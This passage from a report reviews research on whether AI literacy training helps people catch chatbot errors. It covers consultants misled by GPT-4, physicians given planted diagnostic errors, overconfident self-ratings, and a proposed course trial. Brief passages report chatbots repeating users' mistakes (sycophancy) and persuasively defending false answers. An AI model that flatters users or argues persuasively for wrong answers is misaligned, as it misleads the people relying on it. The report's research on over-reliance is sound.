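But the feedback mostly taught people which chatbot to distrust. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot defended either a true answer or a false one, and defending the true one gave it an advantage only with people who were already very confident of their own answer. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, similarly found that the more errors people saw from an AI that drew diagrams, the less they used it (577 participants). Learning how reliable a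 chatbot is helps when it is nearly always wrong, but when it is right 95 times in 100, that knowledge favors accepting every answer and doesn't help the user find the five errors.

Teaching people where a model fails can tell them which answers to doubt. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use an AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, taught them descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail.

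This is encouraging for the step of deciding whether to trust the model. But the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group. They also misapplied some of what they had learned. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. An earlier study using the same kind of lesson found that people with the model's help answered no more questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can rightly decide not to trust the model and still be unable to solve the problem alone.

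*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed public data and found a similar gap. In one study, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better judges of their own performance, but they did no better when the AI's advice was wrong.

### Whether better prompting can stand in for checking

Better prompts prevent errors caused by missing information, but they don't show the user which errors remain. Suppose a chatbot gives 30 wrong answers in 100, 20 of them because of vague prompts. A user who learns to write perfect prompts will get only 10 wrong answers, which is a larger improvement than most people achieve by checking. But if that user accepts every answer, they will accept all 10 wrong ones, which are hard to catch because nothing in the prompt suggests that the answer might be wrong.

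Courses are therefore right to teach prompting. Prompts can also make checking quicker, as when the Lehigh students asked for page numbers. But the sycophancy experiment gives little support for leaving the checking to the model, because lessons that included asking for criticism did not measurably reduce how often the chatbot repeated users' mistakes.

Software teachers face the same question, because students can now generate programs they couldn't have written. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education (2026)*, a review of that field, says, "The solution is not simply better prompting." It recommends that students repeatedly see outputs that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but unsuitable in context, and correct for the wrong reason. Students also need an independent way to judge these outputs, such as a test or a specification. This mixture would prevent students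 from succeeding by relying on the chatbot's reputation alone, because the same chatbot would be right in one exercise and wrong in the next.

### Practice on planted errors

No trial published since mid-2025 appears to have given ordinary adults practice on planted errors in chatbot answers and then tested whether they caught more errors than a group that had no practice. Several recent projects come close to this design.

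Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, planted errors in chatbots that learners built themselves. Their workshops had 115 learners aged 8 to 18, about two thirds of them in second or third grade. A separate model graded each learner's instructions to the chatbot. If it rated them vague or incoherent, the system secretly rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it wrong but just as fluent. The errors stopped when the instructions improved.

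The researchers studied what children think makes a chatbot trustworthy and didn't score how many errors the children caught. The design could also teach children who notice the pattern that clear instructions make a chatbot truthful, when in ordinary use a clear question can still get a false answer. Planting some errors regardless of the instructions would fix this.

University teachers have used real model errors in class. In *VArsity (2025)*, a paper on ChatGPT in power engineering courses, 30 students analyzed a solution in which ChatGPT had made three mistakes. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they caught 50 of a possible 90, or 56%, although they were studying the subject and looking for mistakes. One student had first solved the problem independently, which is a good habit. But the student got the same wrong answer as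 ChatGPT, so comparing the two didn't expose the error, and the student didn't know how to proceed.

*Spot the Error* (Moghaddam, 2025) describes a similar activity for 50 linguistics students in Toronto. Groups of two or three look for inconsistencies, hallucinations and overconfident claims in an AI's answer, explain what is wrong, and go back to the course materials for evidence. This is a lesson plan, so it can't show how well the method works, but it covers finding errors, confirming them and acting on them in one class.

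*From Diagnosis to Inoculation (2026)* describes a course where students meet real AI failures, and reports informally that they came to trust AI more selectively. The paper calls for a randomized trial comparing such a course with lessons that only explain AI's flaws and with no lessons. The trial should also check whether practice on one kind of error helps with others, and test people again after a delay. The French pupils took their test after two days, but in research on misinformation, the benefit of practicing on misleading examples weakens after about 13 days without a refresher.

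## Trained consultants and physicians who accepted wrong answers

The studies closest to such a trial tested professionals rather than the public. In 2023, researchers chose a task they expected a chatbot to get wrong and gave it to management consultants. In 2025, another team planted errors in a chatbot's advice to physicians. Both groups knew their subject far better than most people know the things they ask a chatbot about. Some of the consultants and all of the physicians had also taken lessons that covered how AI fails.

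### Consultants and a misleading task

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, tested 758 junior staff of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with OpenAI's GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven limit of what an AI can do. The AI handles some tasks easily but fails at others that look no harder.

The researchers randomly assigned each consultant one of two kinds of task, one of which had a right answer. For that task, consultants read interviews with executives at an invented company, looked through a spreadsheet of its results, and told the chief executive which of three brands to invest in. According to BCG's own account of the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), the researchers made the problem complex enough that GPT-4's first answer would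 be wrong. Consultants could still solve it by weighing the evidence themselves or by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through. Taking part counted toward performance reviews and bonuses, so everyone had a reason to try.

A third of these consultants worked without AI, a third used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training. The trainers explained good practice and demonstrated it on a sample task. They showed an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned against relying on it heavily for this kind of problem. The consultants then tried GPT-4 on a similar task they had just done without it.

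| Group | Chose the right brand |
|---|---|
| No AI | 85% |
| GPT-4 without training | About 70% |
| GPT-4 after training | About 60% |

MIT Sloan reports that the share of correct answers fell by 13 percentage points among untrained consultants who used GPT-4 and by 24 points among trained ones. Since 85% of consultants could solve the problem unaided, GPT-4 must have led at least one in seven of the untrained consultants who would otherwise have been right to a wrong answer, and more than one in four of the trained ones.

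It is less certain that the training did harm. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 126 people, and chance would produce a gap this wide between the two GPT-4 groups about one time in 15. But the same numbers almost rule out a benefit. Half an hour of training that included a warning and a demonstrated failure, which is more than several public courses offer, did not help people reject a wrong answer a few minutes later.

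Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, but they add that the result doesn't mean all training is ineffective. Many consultants told them that GPT-4's reasons were very convincing, although the model wrote them after making its recommendation. In MIT Sloan's article, Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI.

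The training also lacked the kind of feedback that helped the engineering students in the life-support simulation. Candelon and colleagues describe no step in which trainers told the consultants whether GPT-4 had got the practice task right. A consultant who believed a fluent wrong answer during practice would have started the real task with more trust in the tool.

The other half of the consultants invented new products and wrote plans to sell them, which GPT-4 did well. Those with GPT-4 scored 40% higher than those without it. Graders tended to rank work lower the more it differed from GPT-4's draft, by about 17 percentile points for every 10% of difference. This is a correlation, and weaker writers may have edited more. Still, a general instruction to distrust GPT-4 would have been bad advice for this half of the experiment, though good for the other.

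The experiment is out of date as a measure of AI. Later models work through a problem before answering, which the consultants had to prompt GPT-4 to do, so a current model would probably choose the right brand. One of the first such models, OpenAI's o1-preview, already outperformed physicians on some common clinical reasoning tasks, as Shalini Kathuria Narang reports for the medical publisher JMIR. The finding about people is less dated. Many consultants accepted a persuasive wrong answer when they could have found the right one themselves. Better models make such answers rarer, but they don't give people practice in recognizing them.

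### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had far more preparation. Between June and August 2025, the researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The trial's entry rules also required hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration. That would be enough for a rating of "practises" on finding errors on the yardstick.

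Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could use ordinary reference sources and could choose to read a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each patient. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers planted a serious error in three of the six recommendations, choosing mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to identify. The other 22 had access to recommendations with no planted errors.

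*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one such case. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It based this on an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, but the case description contained no such test.

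The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score. Physicians named their three most likely diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose one, and proposed up to three next steps. Experts who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each part, giving two points for a fully correct answer and one for a partly correct one, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan the team registered before the trial.

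| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Score for the chosen diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, planted errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and the score for the chosen diagnosis by 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on each flawed case. The effect on people who read the bad advice was larger, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the remaining 30% lost nothing, the physicians who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

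### A control group that had ChatGPT too

Both groups in the trial could use ChatGPT, but Qazi's lecture abstract, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the 14-point drop as "relative to unassisted physicians." The trial's registration may have encouraged this mistake, because it labels the physicians who received error-free advice a "No Intervention group." Anyone who relied on the abstract would conclude that trained physicians did worse with a fallible chatbot than with none, which the trial didn't test.

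The team had tested something similar earlier, in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 58 licensed physicians completed that trial. All first took 20 hours of training, which included recognizing AI errors, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. The researchers then randomly assigned half to use GPT-4o alongside conventional online resources and half to use the conventional resources alone.

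| | Conventional resources only | With GPT-4o as well |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 42.6% | 71.4% |
| Average time per case | 635 seconds | 604 seconds |

The adjusted gain was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and it took no extra time. This large gain seems to make a strong case for letting trained physicians use a chatbot.

Both groups had taken the course, however, so the gain came from access to GPT-4o. Qazi's lecture abstract credits the 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention." This second mistake matters more here because a reader would take it as proof that AI literacy training works. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so neither can show whether the training helped, or by how much.

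The course might have helped, judging by one other trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), American physicians given an LLM without such a course did not diagnose significantly better than colleagues with conventional resources. But the two trials differed in the model, the physicians and their working conditions, any of which could explain the different results.

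The earlier Pakistani trial also found under-reliance. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so they must have passed over some of its good advice or failed to ask for it. A physician who had copied its answers would usually have done better, but the physicians beat the AI in 31% of cases and needed to know which ones those were. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed.

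### Misled, or left without help

The trial with planted errors had no group working without AI, which creates a subtler problem. Its physicians could lose points by believing a wrong recommendation, or by recognizing it as wrong, ignoring it, and then having to manage without the help the other group was getting.

The earlier trial, in which access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points a case, gives a rough idea of how large the second loss could be. If the physicians in the later trial had caught every planted error and used only conventional resources in those three cases, their average over all six would have dropped by 27.5 × 3/6, or about 13.8 points, compared with the observed drop of 14.0.

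So a group that never believed a wrong answer could, in principle, have produced almost the same result. That probably isn't the full explanation, because physicians in the later trial scored much higher overall. Good advice may therefore have helped them less, in which case being misled would account for more of the drop. Other experiments that measured performance without AI have also found that wrong advice makes experts less accurate than they are unaided. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac describes, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points compared with working without AI. The BCG experiment also had a group without AI, and the consultants with GPT-4 did worse than that group.

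In the Pakistani trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed. The trial doesn't show how many of them were misled, or that the training was useless. Perhaps untrained physicians would have lost 25 points instead of 14. To find out, researchers would have to give flawed and sound advice to both trained and untrained physicians, and compare them with trained and untrained physicians working without AI.

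The team has since tested whether information about ChatGPT's reliability helps physicians who already have AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in three recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light color for each recommendation. The color was based on the average rating from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

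This fits the earlier finding that new information helps people judge an answer more than rewording does. But the study's design probably makes the traffic light look more effective than it is. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice by hand, so the rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. If ChatGPT had made a mistake on its own, the rating models might well have made it too, and the light could then have been green for wrong advice.

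### The same problem with less training

Public courses give people far less preparation than these professionals had. The physicians' training lasted about 17 times as long as the Labor Department's seven text-message lessons, and the cases came from their own profession. BCG's half hour of training is closer to what the public gets, but the consultants who took it were solving problems typical of their jobs.

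Expertise seems to protect people somewhat. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers did about equally well, at 79.7% and 82.3% correct. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers fell to 19.8% and the very experienced ones to 45.5%. In the BCG experiment, too, GPT-4's wrong answer hurt the consultants who had done best on a practice task less than it hurt the average consultant, though their performance still fell by 17%. A member of the public asking about a rash or a lease usually knows less about the subject than the least experienced of these radiologists knew about mammograms.

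Laypeople can still catch some errors. The planted error about the 55-year-old woman could be caught in two ways. Noticing that the antibodies pointed to a different disease takes medical knowledge, but noticing that the AI had cited a test nobody had done only requires comparing the answer with the case description. A patient who typed in her own symptoms and got that reply could spot the invented test more easily than a physician, because she would know she never had one. A short course could teach people to check whether an answer relies on facts they never supplied, and could have them practise on planted examples.

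For the rest, an untrained person often does best to ask someone who knows. The physicians in the trial couldn't do that, since they had about 12 minutes per case and no colleague to ask. Someone worried about a symptom can usually wait a day and see a doctor. The Australian animation about health questions suggests that a rule for recognizing which questions to take to a doctor is easier to teach than diagnosis.

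That safeguard depends on the doctor's judgment being independent of the chatbot's. Ashoo (2026) notes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that patients now arrive with diagnoses from consumer chatbots, and that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, holds physicians responsible for any harm from their use of AI. A physician who consults the same model may get the same wrong answer and repeat it to the patient. Patients can reduce that risk by describing their symptoms first and mentioning the chatbot's diagnosis only after the doctor has offered one.

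## How programs measure what people learned

The researchers who tested physicians planted errors and scored how the physicians responded. Public programs mostly publish figures that are easier to collect, such as enrollment. Elements of AI has more than 2 million registered participants from over 170 countries, according to Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*. In 2021, The Nomad Today reported that 15.9% of those who enrolled completed the course. At that rate, about 320,000 of the 2 million would have finished.

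Course platforms also publish enrollment growth. ITWeb's *Spike in AI course enrolments in SA* (2026) reports Coursera data showing that enrollments in AI courses in South Africa rose 75% in a year, and enrollments in critical thinking courses rose 132%. These figures are good evidence of demand for critical thinking courses, but they don't measure whether anyone got better at critical thinking.

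| Published result | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollments | Google AI Essentials: more than 900,000 in 2024 | Advertising, or worry about falling behind at work |
| Completions | Elements of AI: 15.9% of those enrolled | How long or hard the course is |
| Certificates | Elements of AI: for doing 90% of the exercises and getting half right | Learners who knew the material already |
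| Satisfaction | Lehigh University: 73% found the course very or extremely valuable | A good teacher, or an interesting subject |
| Self-rated confidence | Lehigh University: confidence in detecting hallucinations rose from 2.88 to 4.08 out of 5 | Familiarity with the subject |

The certificate rule comes from Jamk, a Finnish university of applied sciences that gives its students credit for the course. This rule is the strongest evidence in the table because the exercises have right answers, but they cover how AI works rather than how to catch its errors.

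None of these programs appears to have published results from a performance test given before and after its course. Lehigh came closest by surveying students at both points, but it asked them to rate their own ability.

### Why self-ratings mislead

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people judge their own work when a chatbot helps. In the first of two studies, 246 American adults solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message per problem. Afterward, they estimated how many problems they had got right.

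On average, participants solved 12.98 problems but thought they had solved 16.50. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so participants did slightly worse than they would have by copying its answers. Fifty-nine percent said they relied on it heavily, for instance by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Their confidence ratings averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Between one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the right one would have the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who checks only the answers they feel unsure about would therefore miss many of the errors.

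The second study offered a bonus for an accurate estimate and added a group without AI. It analyzed 452 people.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |

The bonus did not make people judge their own performance accurately, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the first result. The title of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* is misleading, because people who worked without AI in the second study overestimated themselves by just as much. Fernandes and colleagues found a larger bias with AI when they compared the first study with an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without it. The second study is the fairer comparison, since they recruited both groups in the same way and offered them the same bonus.

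*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests why AI might still make self-assessment harder. Novices' essays used to show their inexperience, which gave the writers some warning of their limits, but a novice with a chatbot can now hand in work that looks expert. After a prompting course, learners may see their work improve and conclude that their judgment has improved too.

The best-known finding from the Aalto research is that people with more AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with SNAIL, a 31-item questionnaire in which people rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application of AI. Only technical understanding had a significant link with overestimating one's score, and the correlation was small (0.21). Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy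 brings more overconfidence," which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

Because SNAIL is itself a self-rating, the link may also arise because people who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire are likely to be generous about their test scores too. The study therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Its more useful result for judging courses is that none of the three SNAIL ratings predicted how many problems people solved (correlations from −0.06 to 0.06).

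Other studies have also found little or no correlation between how people rate their AI literacy and how they score on a test of it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that measured both in the same people and found a correlation of 0.055, with a confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156, so the true correlation could be zero. One of the three gave 514 adults a 51-question test called AICOS, described in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), and found a correlation of 0.04. All three came from one research program and used versions of the same self-rating scale, and the largest reported a correlation inconsistent with its significance level. Verí therefore treats the result as exploratory.

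In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat stronger link between self-ratings and test scores among 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers. The participants rated themselves on 15 statements and answered 25 multiple-choice questions about classroom situations. The correlations between the parts of the two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Some participants overestimated their AI literacy and others underestimated it, so a program couldn't correct its survey by subtracting the same amount from everyone's self-rating.

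Self-ratings also did not predict what the French pupils did with their chatbot, and the Estonian pupils who read the full text felt better informed but did not make better decisions. An effective course could even lower people's self-ratings, because a learner who misses four of five planted errors in an exercise has good reason to leave less confident.

### Tests with right answers

Most instruments for measuring AI literacy are still self-ratings. Peh and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found 16 scales, only three of them performance-based. The term "performance-based" can mislead because it often covers multiple-choice knowledge tests, which Peh and colleagues separate from tests that observe people working with AI.

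One of the better knowledge tests is GLAT, the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions, dropped five that did not separate strong from weak students, and checked the remaining 20 with 355 university students. In a further study, 83 students did tasks with a chatbot, and their GLAT scores predicted their results better than their self-rated ChatGPT skills did.

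GLAT includes an AI output, but no question presents a faulty one for students to catch. One question quotes a chatbot's summary of a research paper, which reports that more screen time goes with shorter attention spans in children. Students choose whether to accept the summary, ask the chatbot for more detail, compare it with the original paper, or get a second summary from another AI tool. The question is good because two of the wrong options are mistakes that careful people make, but students never see the paper, so they can't tell whether the summary is wrong. Another question describes a customer service chatbot that gives outdated information, and the wording identifies the fault.

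Measured against the yardstick's steps, GLAT tests whether people know that outputs need checking, but it doesn't test whether they can check one. Some of its content is also becoming outdated. One question is whether a language model is unlikely to summarize the latest financial trends accurately, but the answer depends on whether the chatbot can search the web.

Scenario questions come closer to real work. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test in which US Navy and Marine Corps trainees read about a situation involving AI, then decide what caused a problem or how to fix it. Their scores agreed well with their results in a practical competition. But here too, the question already identifies a problem for trainees to diagnose, whereas a chatbot user first has to notice that something is wrong.

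Tests based on observing people work with AI avoid that weakness but can have another. Peh and colleagues point out that tests like the one in CollabSkill, a research project that observes workers using AI agents on tasks from their own occupations, don't screen out tasks the AI can do alone, and that it does well on many tasks. A person who accepted everything could therefore get a high score. For example, on the Aalto problems, access to ChatGPT raised scores by more than three problems even though many participants barely checked its answers. To measure whether people check the AI's answers, a test needs some tasks the AI gets wrong.

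### The PISA test planned for 2029

The largest test of these skills will be the media and AI literacy assessment in PISA 2029, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. ACER, the Australian research council that will run the survey, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the assessment will measure. It recommends spending a quarter of the test time on analyzing and evaluating content, which includes tracing an AI system's claims back to their original sources.

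The draft does allow for tasks that use faulty AI output. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues suggest that students might examine an AI text generator's responses and separate accurate ones from erroneous or manipulative ones. This would test whether students can find errors when some responses are accurate. But it is one suggestion among many, and the final test may not include it.

Their detailed example checks a news story instead of a chatbot's answer:

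1. The student plays a journalist, and a manager sends a news story through a chat tool.
2. The student searches a simulated version of the web and opens several pages.
3. The student decides whether the story is accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate.
4. The student sends the manager that verdict, with links to the sources that support it.

This is a real test of whether students can confirm a claim, because they have to choose the search terms and judge the sources. The simulated web also lets the test designers know in advance what a careful student could find. They could replace the news story with a chatbot's reply without changing anything else. At the end, students might ask a simulated AI system to make a picture or polish a caption, but that practices prompting.

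Vargas-Madriz and colleagues plan to ask students how much teaching about AI they have had, so analysts could compare that with their PISA scores. PISA still won't show which courses work. Schools that teach AI literacy early may also have more money or better teachers, and a survey can't fully separate those effects from the effect of the lessons.

### A simple test of a course

A program could find out whether its own course works with a fairly small trial:

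1. Recruit 250 people who want to take the course. Randomly choose half to take it now, and have the others wait until the study ends.
2. When the first half finish, give all 250 people 20 short chatbot answers, two of them wrong. People can look things up, and nobody tells them how many answers are wrong. They accept or reject each one.
3. Record how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many right answers each group rejected.
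4. Repeat the test six weeks later with 20 new answers.

Randomly assigning people to the course or a waiting list prevents already careful people from selecting themselves into the course. The two groups should start out about equally good at catching errors, so a test before the course is unnecessary. The program has to count everyone it assigned to the course, including those who dropped out. If only one in six finishes, the finishers are probably more diligent than the people on the waiting list, and comparing those two groups would make the course look more effective than it is.

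Keeping wrong answers rare in a test rules out a course that works only when people expect errors. When half the answers are wrong, suspicion is justified far more often than it is with an accurate model. Even two wrong answers in 20 is more than many users would meet in practice. With one error in 50, each person would need 100 answers to see two errors, which would take two and a half hours at the Estonian pupils' pace of about a minute and a half per answer.

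Scoring both kinds of mistake rules out a course that teaches only suspicion. The following figures are invented:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | *d′* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 60% | 10% | 1.03 | 85.0% |
| Course A | 45% | 10% | 1.41 | 86.5% |
| Course B | 45% | 19% | 1.00 | 78.4% |

A program that published only the first column would make the two courses look equally good, although only Course A improved people's judgment. Publishing only the last column would hide most of Course A's effect, because total accuracy hardly changes when there are few errors to catch. With 125 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in over-reliance from 60% to 45%. It would need to recruit more because some people won't return for the second test.

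The second test rules out an effect from having just heard a warning, because six weeks is long enough for the kind of fading seen in misinformation research to show up. It uses new answers so that people can't rely on memory. Each answer should also have a right and a wrong version, shown to different people, so that the wrong answers don't happen to cover the hardest subjects.

This test is easier than real life in one respect, because it asks people to judge every answer, which nobody asks chatbot users to do at home. A good result would therefore need a follow-up in which people use the answers for another purpose, such as writing an email, and have to notice the error unprompted. But if a course doesn't help people catch errors on this test, it probably won't help them at home either.

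The Labor Department is well placed to run such a trial because people join its course by text message. It could delay the first lesson for a randomly chosen half of new learners and send both groups the same short questions, each with the passage needed to check the answer.
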